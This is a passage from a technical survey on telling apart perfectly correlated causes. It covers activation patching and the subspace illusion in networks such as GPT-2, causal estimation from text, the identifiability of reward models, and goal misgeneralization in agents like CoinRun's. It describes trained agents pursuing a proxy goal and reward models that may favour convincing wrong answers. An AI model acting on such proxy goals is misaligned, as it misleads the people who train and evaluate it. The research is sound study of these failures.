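| Class B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
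| Midpoint of class A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit flips both class-B activations to class A, but for the first one, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is zero on all four natural activations. In each natural activation, h₃ + h₄ is at least as large as h₁ + h₂. The edit reverses this inequality by subtracting 0.5 from an h₄ that was already 0. A researcher who looked only at the output would miss this and think she had found the direction the circuit uses to tell the classes apart.

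The second activation flips through unit 1, which class A also uses, so only one of the two flips depends on the silent unit. The second flip still isn't entirely normal, because unit 1's sum would be exactly 0 without the 0.25 from h₄, which is always 0 in class A.

Grant and colleagues then moved the edited activations to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, which here is the line segment between its two activations. Unit 3 became inactive and the decision no longer flipped. They took this as confirmation that the flip had come from an unnatural activation.

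The bottom row of the table weakens that test. For both edited activations, the nearest point is the midpoint of class A, which scores 0, so the circuit doesn't classify the average of class A as class A. Every other point on the line scores above zero; for example, (0.6, 0.4, 1, 0) scores 0.05. Moving an edit to the midpoint therefore cancels any flip, including the one through unit 1. The argument against the first flip doesn't depend on this test, because the table already shows that this flip runs through unit 3.

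The researchers chose these weights by hand, so the circuit shows that an edit can succeed through a silent unit, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

### Harmless and pernicious departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. In the game with three possible encoders, every change to the second number is harmless in this sense because it lies in the null space.

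They also describe a harmless departure in a part of the activation that does affect behaviour. Suppose a network uses only the sign of a number in its activation, and the number is about 1 for small objects and about 5 for large ones. Patching the 1 into the activation for a large object produces a combination that never occurs naturally. The behaviour stays the same, because both numbers are positive.

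A pernicious departure from normal activations triggers a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or group of units that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the edit. Whether a departure is harmful depends on the researcher's claim. For example, adding a vector that the next layer's weights cancel out doesn't change that layer's output, so it can't affect a claim about that output. It does change the individual products that the layer sums, so it can invalidate a claim about what one weight contributes.

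The harm may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended their circuit with a third class, C, and a number c that represents the context. After the edit to the first class-B activation, the outputs are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and c − 0.5 for C, and a tie goes to the earlier class. The circuit therefore answers A when c is at most 0.75 and C when c is higher. With natural activations, it never answers C unless c exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested the edit only at small values of c would see the result she wanted and miss this change. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting departures that affect the later layers and trying each edit in varied contexts.

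Another of their examples resembles the problem of the coin and the wall. A layer computes h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, and the sign of the result decides the class. On natural inputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel, and only h₃ and h₄ affect the class. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h₂ from the second activation into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with output −1. The class flips although h₃ and h₄ haven't changed.

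Grant and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely in practice, because it generally requires two rows of the preceding weight matrix to be multiples of each other. They add that it could arise if the inputs vary in only a few ways. Inputs with perfectly correlated cues are of this kind. If h₁ responds to the coin and h₂ to the wall, the two are equal on every training frame, so a layer can subtract one from the other without causing training errors.

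Patching h₂ alone then makes h₁ and h₂ differ in a way they never did in training, so the patch counts as pernicious. But a level with a wall and no coin would produce the same kind of difference without any edit. The edit is misleading for a researcher who wants to explain behaviour on training levels. It could be a correct warning for a designer who fears that the cues will separate, but only if h₁ and h₂ register the coin and the wall, which edits alone can't establish.

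### Pulling edits towards natural activations

To reduce departures of both kinds, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. Suppose that after an edit the activation should represent the value u of one variable and w of another. The researcher collects natural activations from inputs that have both values and averages them to get a target, h_CL. If ĥ is the edited activation, the loss is

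L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL).

The first part grows with the distance between the two vectors, and the second falls as their directions align. Training minimises ε · L_CL plus the usual DAS loss, which measures whether the edited network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

They first applied this to an existing Boundless DAS experiment on a seven-billion-parameter language model. At small values of ε, the edited activations moved closer to natural ones, and the edits produced the predicted answer about as often as before.

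They also tested the loss on synthetic activations. Each had 18 numbers, two that carried features and 16 that were noise. One feature had two possible values and the other had five, which gave ten classes. They trained a small classifier on these activations, then learned which direction to patch to change a feature. Here they applied the CL loss only within the learned subspaces and compared it with the usual loss.

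| Training objective for the edit | Distance from natural activations, in the two feature dimensions | Edits with the predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 99.7% ± 0.1 |
| CL loss alone | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 99.88% ± 0.05 |

The distance fell by 78%, while accuracy was already close to its ceiling. The CL loss improved accuracy more clearly in a harder test, in which the researchers learned the direction on four tightly spaced classes and tested it on four widely spaced ones, then did the reverse.

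They also ran a regression across 30 training runs. Accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in distance, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Because the runs used three different objectives, the regression can't separate the effect of distance from other effects of the objective. The strength of the correlation between the two features is also unclear, because the paper gives their noise a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.2, and the covariance of two variables with equal variances can't exceed that variance.

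The method depends on having inputs with the wanted values. In the language-model experiment, few texts in the dataset had the right combination, so Grant and colleagues generated a new one for each edit. In the coin game, an edit that removes the coin and leaves the wall needs this target:

h_CL = average activation over frames with the wall and no coin.

Training contains no such frames, so there are no vectors to average and the average is undefined. The same empty cell made the adjustment formula undefined. The researcher could fill it by generating the missing frames, but could then watch what the agent does in them.

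She might instead build a separate target for each cue, taking the wall part from the average over frames with a wall and the coin part from the average over frames without a coin. Both averages exist, and they are (2, 2) and (0, 0). To use them, she has to decide which number in the activation belongs to which cue. If she assigns the first number to the coin, the target is (0, 2), and if she assigns the second, it is (2, 0). Patching the chosen number from a frame with neither cue matches the corresponding target exactly, so the distance is 0 either way and she cannot use the loss to choose between the assignments.

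Even when suitable inputs exist, the average of their activations may be a poor target. In the four-number circuit, the average of the two class-A activations scores 0, so the CL loss would pull edits meant to produce class A towards a point the circuit classifies as B. The synthetic experiment avoided this problem because each class formed a single cluster.

### The subspace-patching illusion

A related problem came to light in 2023, when Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that patching one direction can control a network's output even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, restate their example with a network that copies a number x. Its activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃:

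- The first number varies with x, but the output ignores it.
- The second number affects the output, but it is always 0, so it is dormant.
- The third number carries x to the output.

Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) from an input with x = −1 into one with x = 1 replaces the average of the first two numbers, 0.5, with −0.5 and keeps the difference between them. So (1, 0, 1) becomes (0, −1, 1), and the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. This is the output for x = −1, although the third number, which determines the output on ordinary inputs, hasn't changed.

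The direction combines a number that varies on ordinary inputs with one that affects the output. Patching the first two numbers together gives (−1, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so patching a single direction within this pair changes the output even though patching the whole pair doesn't. The parasite features in Sutter and colleagues' singular-and-plural example combine two directions in a similar way, but there the direction that affects the output does vary on ordinary inputs.

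Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to school and John gives a phone to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". They used DAS to find directions that carry the position of the repeated name, and they measured how far a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. They searched in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to, and in one of the model's MLP layers, blocks of neurons that read from the stream and write back to it. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote the results:

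| Patch | Fall in the preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Whole residual vector | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% (a small rise) |

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP direction an illusion because the layer as a whole barely mattered and earlier research on the task had not included it in the relevant circuit. They also gave an MLP layer random weights and could still learn a direction with a strong effect, so the search for a direction can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing.

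They accepted that "illusion" involves a judgement about which units are the right ones. The three-number example shows why. The third number's direction satisfies

(0, 0, 3) = (1, −1, 2) − (1, −1, −1).

The activation varies along (1, −1, 2), which has no effect on the output, and never varies along (1, −1, −1), which does affect it. Someone who started with these two directions would see (1, 1, 0) as the genuine route and the third number as the illusion. Preferring the third number requires a reason to treat the individual numbers as the network's real parts. For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues had such a reason from earlier circuit research.

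Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the term in a 2024 reply, arguing that such a direction may be evidence of latent causal structure in the network and that researchers need not regard it as a worrying error.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) offers a different defense of subspace patching. Its method divides the activation into subspaces that share as little information as possible. The paper argues that the illusion requires subspaces that share a great deal of information, so the method would not find such a division. The researchers also patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues had recommended.

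That defence doesn't work for perfectly correlated cues. In the three-number example, the third number shares all its information with the first, so the rule would also reject the correct division. In the coin game, the two activation numbers are equal on every training frame, so a method that looks for independent subspaces would keep all the variation along (1, 1) in one subspace. This avoids the illusion but doesn't separate the coin from the wall.

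### When a part has more effect than the whole

In both GPT-2 comparisons, a learned direction had more effect than the whole vector that contained it. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this can happen without a dormant direction. For small changes, the effects of patching an activation's orthogonal parts add up to the effect of patching the whole activation, so one part can have more effect than the whole whenever the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

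The two-number coin game shows this exactly, because its downstream layers are linear. Let Δ be the change from a frame with both cues to a frame with neither, which is (−2, −2), and let w = (1, 0) hold the weights on the two numbers. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

(w · d)(d · Δ).

| Patch | New activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers | (0, 0) | −2 |
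| First number | (0, 2) | −2 |
| Second number | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (0.92, 0.38) | (−0.41, 1) | −2.41 |
| Direction (−0.38, 0.92) | (2.41, 1) | +0.41 |

The output can fall by at most 2.41, along the direction (0.92, 0.38). Training that always favours a bigger effect would lead to this direction, even though it makes the output −0.41, which no training frame produces. The perpendicular direction raises the output by 0.41, so the two effects add up to −2.

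Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how often this happens with DAS. In one test, the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review from its last state before the output. Replacing that entire state has the same effect as replacing the whole input, but editing only a direction that DAS learned with its usual objective, cross-entropy, had three times that effect. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess. Over a wider set of tasks and models, directions trained this way came within 7.2% of that effect in three quarters of cases.

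Much of the excess ran through attention, the mechanism by which one position in a text takes information from others. In the film-review task, patching the whole state at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 0.10 of the total effect, while patching the learned direction produced 0.86. With the later attention weights frozen, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09. Some directions also had an effect at sites where whole-state patching had no detectable one, although most of these effects were small.

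The patched changes were never longer than the natural differences between the two activations, so even a modest edit can activate an unusual pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only models without instruction training, and their theory is approximate where the downstream layers are strongly nonlinear.

They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside any learned effect, which is a good check against directions whose effects are large because of the training objective. For the coin, this check can only measure the joint effect of the two cues, because any two training frames that differ in one cue also differ in the other. Patching the first number changes the output by −2, the same as patching the whole activation, so the first number passes the check with all three encoders.

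### Capacity and training

Each successful edit shows that if the downstream layers ever receive the edited activation in the same context, they will produce the output that the researcher saw. The four-number circuit will classify an input as A if it raises unit 3 enough, and the agent will not jump if its activation becomes (0, 2). Tanyel and Ayvaz do not settle whether real inputs can activate the routes that their learned directions used. This is the practical question for the designers of the coin game, because a coin halfway along a level might activate such a route.

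Training behaviour reveals little about such routes. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on every training frame throughout training, gradient descent never adjusts its weights, so they stay at their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. Any effect the unit has when an edit switches it on is then left over from initialization. If a unit was active early in training and later fell silent, its weights may still reflect what the network learned in the meantime. The edit has the same effect in both cases, so telling them apart would require earlier training checkpoints.

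## Studies of text, where the wording fixes the treatment

Suppose a company wants to know whether polite complaints get faster replies than rude ones. It has an archive of emails and a record of how long each took to answer. An email's topic might influence both its tone and the speed of the reply, so a researcher would like to adjust for everything in the text. But the wording determines whether an email is polite, so the probability that it is polite given its full text is always 0 or 1, and positivity fails for every email.

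The same thing happens whenever the treatment is an attribute of a text. Researchers in this field mostly work with learned representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from a text, so their remedies are also relevant to what we can learn from a network's activations.

### Apparent and real violations

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that such a violation may be only apparent. The researcher only needs to adjust for the part of the text that confounds the comparison, and that part may not fix the tone even though the whole text does. The table shows two invented archives of 1,000 complaints in which the topic is the only confounder.

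| | Apparent violation | Real violation |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about bills | 400 polite, 100 rude | 500 polite, 0 rude |
| Complaints about faults | 200 polite, 300 rude | 0 polite, 500 rude |
| Probability of politeness given the full text | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Probability of politeness given the topic | 0.8 or 0.4 | 1 or 0 |

She can compare polite and rude complaints about the same topic when the positivity violation is only apparent, but not when it is real, because topic and tone then coincide as the coin and the wall do.

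She usually can't see which part of a text is the confounding part. Gui and Veitch therefore begin with a theoretical split of the text into three parts:

- X_A depends only on the writer's choice of tone. Examples might be "please" and "thank you".
- X_Z depends only on other things, such as the topic.
- X_AZ depends on both. An example might be an apology for paying late, which belongs in a polite complaint about a bill.

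Their estimand is a controlled direct effect, the expected change in the outcome when the tone changes while X_Z and X_AZ stay as they are in the polite texts. It excludes any effect of politeness that runs through X_AZ.

Their theorem identifies this effect under three conditions. The text must contain every common cause of tone and outcome, in the arrangement that their causal graph describes. Readers must always perceive the tone that the writer intended. Finally, overlap must hold for the confounding parts:

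0 < Pr(A = 1 | X_AZ, X_Z) < 1,

where A = 1 means that the text is polite. This condition is stricter than overlap given the topic, because it includes X_AZ. If apologies for paying late occur only in polite complaints, the condition fails for those complaints, even though other people write rudely about their bills.

### Reducing a text to two predictions

The theorem also shows how to adjust for the confounding parts without finding them. Let Q₁(x) be the expected outcome for text x if its tone is polite and Q₀(x) the expected outcome if its tone is rude, with the confounding parts unchanged. Gui and Veitch prove that adjusting for the pair

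η(x) = (Q₀(x), Q₁(x))

is enough. Suppose the chance of a reply within a day is 0.5 for a rude complaint about a bill and 0.6 for a polite one, and 0.3 and 0.4 for complaints about faults. Every complaint about a bill then has the pair (0.5, 0.6), whatever its actual tone. The pair reveals the topic, which the researcher needs, and hides the tone.

The proof that overlap survives takes one line. The pair is a function of the confounding parts, so

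Pr(A = 1 | η) = E[Pr(A = 1 | X_AZ, X_Z) | η].

The right-hand side is an average of numbers strictly between 0 and 1, so it also lies strictly between 0 and 1.

To estimate the pair, Gui and Veitch train DistilBERT, a small language model, with separate outputs for the two tones. They train the Q₁ output only on polite texts and the Q₀ output only on rude texts. A single output that received both the text and the tone might not use the tone input, because the text already contains the tone. A third output predicts the tone, which makes the network less likely to discard information about confounders. Gui and Veitch split the data into five parts and make the predictions for each part with a network trained on the other four.

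They then fit a simple model that predicts the tone from the two numbers. Its output, g, is an estimated propensity score, the probability of treatment given the covariates. If p is the share of polite texts, the estimated effect is

(1/n) Σ [A(Y − Q₀)/p − (1 − A)(Y − Q₀) · g / (p(1 − g))].

The first part measures how far the outcomes of polite texts exceed the predictions for rude versions of them. The second part uses the rude texts to correct errors in Q₀, giving most weight to those whose pairs resemble the pairs of polite texts. Because of this correction, the errors in Q need only shrink faster than n^(−1/4) for the confidence intervals to be valid in large samples. An estimate based on the predictions alone needs errors that shrink faster than n^(−1/2). At 10,000 texts these two quantities are 0.1 and 0.01, which roughly indicates how much more error the method can tolerate.

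### Results on reviews and complaints

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The treatment was a five-star review as opposed to one or two stars, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated the outcome, so they knew the true effect, which they set to 1 or 0. Across eight settings and 100 simulations of each, they got these results:

| Estimate | Average error | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
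|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups, unadjusted | 1.07 to 2.15 | not reported |
| Predictions alone | 0.08 to 0.56 | 0% to 2% |
| Full method | 0.002 to 0.11 | 57% to 87% |

The full method had a smaller error in seven of the eight settings, but its intervals still missed the true value too often. Gui and Veitch traced this to inaccurate outcome predictions. Coverage rose to almost 95% in the 50 simulations with the most accurate predictions. The choice of model for g also mattered more than the theory suggests. The theorem allows k-nearest neighbours, which averages over the most similar texts, but with it the intervals contained the true value in at most 39% of simulations.

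They also applied the method to consumer complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was a 20-point increase in that probability. Nobody knows the true effect, so the change of sign shows how much the adjustment matters but not whether it is right.

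In the Amazon experiment, Gui and Veitch set the share of five-star reviews at 60% for CDs and 80% for the other products. Overlap therefore held for the confounder by design, so the experiment did not test how the method behaves when the confounder violates overlap.

### The method applied to the coin and the wall

With the coin as the treatment and the wall as the confounder, the overlap condition fails for the same reason that positivity does. Gui and Veitch say that researchers can easily detect such a failure from the propensity score given η if they estimate η well. The table gives the true pairs for four of the agents that produce the same log, in which the agent jumps in 90% of frames with both cues and 10% of frames with neither. Each pair gives the jump rate without the coin, then the rate with it, leaving the wall unchanged.

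| What the agent responds to | Pair in frames with both cues | Pair in frames with neither | Probability of a coin given the pair | Coin's effect in frames with both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin only | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The wall only | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Both cues together, neither alone | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 or 1 | 0.8 |
| Either cue | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0 or 1 | 0 |

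The check would work with the true pairs, because it passes only for the agent that ignores the wall, and the wall is not a confounder for that agent.

But the researcher has to estimate the pairs from the log. In a frame with both cues, Q₀ is the jump rate for a wall without a coin, which no training frame shows. The network was trained on Q₀ only in frames with neither cue, so its estimate here is an extrapolation. Because the four logs are identical, the same training run would produce the same estimated pairs and the same verdict for all four agents, and that verdict would be wrong for at least one of them.

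The check could easily pass. A constant output of 0.1 fits Q₀ perfectly, and a constant output of 0.9 fits Q₁ perfectly. The estimated pair would then be (0.1, 0.9) in every frame and the propensity score would be 0.5, which looks like ideal overlap. The formula would give a coin effect of 0.8, the same as the unadjusted difference, with a 95% interval of about 0.79 to 0.81 for 10,000 frames. The true effect is 0 for an agent that responds only to the wall.

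The check could also fail. The outputs share a representation that includes the wall, so Q₀ might return a different number in frames with the wall. The pairs would then differ between the two kinds of frame, and the propensity scores would be 0 or 1. Whether the researcher gets this warning depends on how the network extrapolates.

### When the representation contains the treatment

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, show that a warning may also be a false alarm. They measure how much a representation reveals about the treatment by R, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from it. For any margin α, they prove that

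Pr(propensity score between α and 1 − α) ≤ R/α.

If a classifier can identify polite texts with a 1% error rate, at most 10% of texts have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and if it makes no errors, no texts do.

Neubrander and colleagues retested Gui and Veitch's estimator on about 13,500 products with Amazon reviews, where the treatment was whether the sentiment words were positive or negative. At least 85% of the estimated propensity scores were exactly 0 or 1, and typically only 2% to 6% were between 0.1 and 0.9. When they trained their own network with the sentiment words hidden, 16% to 27% were in that range. Much of the concentration of scores near 0 and 1 therefore seems to have come from the words that defined the treatment, which makes it an apparent violation of positivity.

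The count of exact zeros and ones exaggerates the contrast between the two methods. Neubrander and colleagues estimated the scores for Gui and Veitch's method with a random forest, which can return exactly 0 or 1. They took the scores for their own method from a neural network, whose outputs are almost never exactly 0 or 1.

Their remedy is to mask the words that define the treatment before the network learns a representation, so "I loved this book" becomes "I [blank] this book". They prove that if the masked text carries no information about the treatment beyond what the true confounders carry, propensity scores based on the masked text are no more extreme than those based on the confounders.

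Masking could help a researcher tell the two kinds of violation apart. If she removes the coin from every frame and a classifier can still tell perfectly which frames had one, the rest of the frame determines the treatment. In the coin game the classifier could use the wall, so this test would correctly detect a real violation. However, she would have to remove the coin without a trace, since the classifier could also use a grey patch left in its place. Neubrander and colleagues give a similar example in which only treated texts contain masked words. The researcher also has to know what to remove, which she doesn't when the treatment is whether an answer is correct.

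Their full method would make this test unreliable, because it penalizes propensity scores outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 during training. With the penalty, 87% to 98% of scores fell in this range. Even when the network's input included the sentiment words, the penalty alone put 76% to 90% of scores there. A researcher who used the penalty in the coin game could get scores in this range for cues that always occur together.

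In simulations with a known effect, masking plus the penalty had the lowest mean squared error in three of four settings. The design favoured this combination because the researchers extracted the simulated confounders from the masked text.

A related problem arises when the text records confounders and the treatment is something other than the text. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) considers clinical notes and the decision to give intravenous fluids to patients at risk of sepsis. In a simulation, treatment depended on one hidden confounder with good overlap, but as the number of redundant features in the data grew, more of the estimated propensity scores fell below 0.03 or above 0.97.

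Zhang and Cai select a small set of words and test whether adjusting for them is enough. They predict the treatment and the outcome from these words and check whether the two sets of errors are independent. Dependence is evidence that the words omit a confounder. This test has no power when cues are perfectly correlated. The wall predicts the coin without error, so every error for the treatment is 0 and there is no dependence to detect.

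### Removing the treatment from a representation

A researcher could instead leave the text unchanged and erase the treatment from its representation. Neubrander and colleagues tried this with LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a concept. They simulated documents with 18 confounding topics and two topics that defined the treatment, and set the true effect to 0.5.

| Adjustment by outcome regression | Bias | Documents with propensity scores outside 0.1 to 0.9 |
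|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | not applicable |
| All 20 topics | 0.019 | 99.98% |
| All 20 topics after LEACE | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Topics learned after masking | 0.009 | 1.7% |

LEACE produced the best overlap but left as much bias as no adjustment. A confounder helps to predict the treatment, so erasing everything that predicts the treatment also erases the information needed to adjust for the confounder.

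We can see why in a version of the coin game where the cues agree in 90% of frames. An agent that responds only to the wall has a jump rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in frames with the coin and 0.18 in frames without it, a difference of 0.64. The data are enough to identify the coin's effect, since ordinary adjustment for the wall gives the correct value, 0. But suppose the researcher first subtracts from the wall variable its average among frames with the same coin status. The new variable has an average of 0 both with and without the coin, so a linear regression on it and the coin attributes the whole 0.64 to the coin.

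Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use a similar subtraction, called residualisation, on texts that they produced by steering. They chose features related to subjects such as insults and Marxism from sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of directions that Grant and colleagues also tested. They then prompted a language model to reply to a text while they added a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations. With 300 source texts from each of three datasets, 25 steering strengths and 81 combinations of feature and dataset, they generated 607,500 replies.

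Steering can create combinations of attributes that don't appear in an archive of existing emails, but it can also change several attributes at once. In one of their examples, a speaker asks a city council to ban leaf blowers. The unsteered model replies courteously and supports the ban, but when it is strongly steered towards insults, it mocks the speaker and dismisses the proposal. If readers reacted badly to the steered reply, the cause could be the insults or the disagreement.

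Feldman and colleagues therefore adjust for the rest of the reply. They define the treatment by how strongly the feature was active while the model wrote, and compare the top fifth of replies with the bottom fifth. They represent each reply by an embedding, a list of numbers from a separate network that summarises its meaning. The full embeddings predicted the treatment almost perfectly, so they tried two ways of removing it:

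- For each number in the embedding, they predicted its value from the treatment and subtracted the prediction.
- They dropped the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because it held much of the information about the treatment.

They simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. The ranges below cover the three language models that they steered.

| Adjustment | Average error in the overall effect | Typical error in effects for particular texts |
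|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | 3.9 to 4.3 | 4.4 to 4.6 |
| Subtracting predictions | 1.2 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| Dropping the first component | 1.0 to 1.2 | 2.0 to 2.1 |

Both kinds of removal cut the error by well over half, but an error of 1.0 to 1.6 on an effect of 5 is still large. These figures exclude features that responded poorly to steering or made the text incoherent. For the excluded features in one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the average error was 379 after subtracting predictions and 0.8 after dropping the first component.

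The simulation also rules out the problem of coinciding cues, because Feldman and colleagues computed the outcomes from the treatment and the embeddings that remained after removal. Nothing discarded could confound the comparison, so the experiment can't show what happens when removal discards a confounder.

Their theorem does cover that case. It bounds the error by 2Lδ, and their proof gives the tighter bound Lδ. Here δ is how much the other attributes still differ between treated and untreated texts after adjustment, and L, like K in the pesticide study, limits how fast the expected outcome can change with those attributes. In the original coin game, the wall variable equals the coin variable, so subtracting the prediction leaves 0 in every frame. The propensity score is then 0.5 everywhere, and the estimate is the unadjusted 0.8. Frames with and without the coin still differ completely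 in whether they show the wall, so δ = 1. For an agent that responds only to the wall, L = 0.8, so the tighter bound is 0.8, which equals the error.

The bound is correct, but to use it the researcher must already know L. Here L is the effect of the wall on the agent, which is what she is trying to find out.

### Correlated features in human ratings

Human ratings can have the same gap. Companies that train language models often ask people which of two responses to a prompt they prefer, fit a reward model that predicts the choice, and use its scores to train the language model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the responses as treatments and the choice as the outcome.

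Positivity can't hold for whole texts, because no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of possible responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with latent positivity. They assume that a few underlying features, such as topic, tone and factual correctness, determine how much a person values a response, and they require every combination of these features to have a non-zero probability of appearing in the data. If this and the other causal assumptions hold, a reward model can learn about a new text from texts with the same features. If two features are perfectly correlated, the model can't separate their effects. In their example, topic and tone are correlated because questions about professional work tend to receive formal answers.

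Consider raters who see correct answers only when those answers are also convincing. In the standard model of such choices, a person prefers one response to another with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r − r′)),

where r and r′ are the rewards of the two responses. Suppose a response that is both correct and convincing beats one that is neither in 88% of comparisons. The two rewards then differ by 2. If the features contribute separately, the ratings fix only the sum of their weights, as the log did for the two regression coefficients.

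| Weight on being correct | Weight on being convincing | How often a convincing wrong answer beats an unconvincing right one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% |

All three reward models fit the ratings equally well, but language models trained on their scores could behave very differently.

### Changing or removing one concept in a text

When someone can write a text that separates two concepts, no statistical method is needed. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about which of two people is better qualified to be a nurse. GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders but kept their ages and skills the same, it still chose the woman in 70% of trials. Its explanations mentioned age and skills but never gender.

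To do this on a larger scale, Matton and colleagues instruct a second language model to edit the questions. Some edits change a concept's value, and others remove the concept so that a reader can't determine its value. Their definitions assume that each concept can change without affecting the others. This is reasonable for gender and age, but it is harder to change whether an answer is correct without changing how convincing it is.

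Removing a concept can also give misleading results when concepts are correlated. If a question no longer states a candidate's gender, the model might still infer it from a name or a hobby. The answers could then stay the same even if gender strongly affects the model. Similarly, in the coin game, an agent that jumps at either cue still jumps in 90% of the frames that show the wall when the coin is removed, so the coin would seem to have no effect. Replacing a concept's value avoids this problem if the new value overrides what the model would infer from the rest of the text.

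## Agents trained where two goals coincide

Researchers control where cues appear in a video-game level, so they can train an agent on levels where two goals coincide, then separate the goals to see which one it pursues. The coin game comes from work by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who posted an early version in 2021 and published it as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They describe their experiments as the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out moves and training makes the moves that led to a reward more likely.

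### Four games and the levels they leave out

| Game | What earned the reward in training | What went with it | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Touching the coin | The right-hand end of the level | Coin in a random place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | The top right-hand corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
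| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Its colour and its shape | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, which uses up one key each | A shortage of keys, so every key was useful | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun and the two mazes, no training level separated the cues, so the positivity violation was deterministic. The agents kept their skills on the test levels. For example, the CoinRun agent still avoided enemies and obstacles on its way to the wrong place.

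In the maze with a line, every reward the agent received was consistent with both "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing". Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which of the two goals the designers meant.

In the keys-and-chests environment, the two goals of collecting keys and opening chests coincide less closely. During training the agent often held a key and still had to find a chest, and only opening chests gave reward, so it had some evidence to distinguish the two goals. But it had no experience of levels with more keys than chests.

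In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the end wall also runs as far right as it can. Moving the coin separates the coin from the end of the level, but it doesn't separate these two goals. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall.

Moving the coin doesn't always separate an agent's scores on the two goals, because an agent that runs right may touch a coin that lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent, trained with the coin always on the right, collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Most of the standard agent's successes may therefore be luck, so the 3.6-point gap is a better guide than the 59% success rate to how much the coin attracted it.

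### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random, as in the test, in some fraction of the levels. When only 2% of the levels were like this, agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and larger fractions reduced this failure further. Slightly fewer than 2% of the levels separated the coin from the end, since a random position is sometimes close to the end.

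The share of separating cases during training influences which agent results, whereas in the agent's log it determined how precisely a researcher could measure a finished agent.

In the maze, they varied how much the two goals differed by placing the cheese at random within a square region in the top right-hand corner and increasing the region's side from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but still relied on location until the region was quite large. When the cheese is two squares from the corner, the two goals do differ, but an agent that heads for the corner first loses little time.

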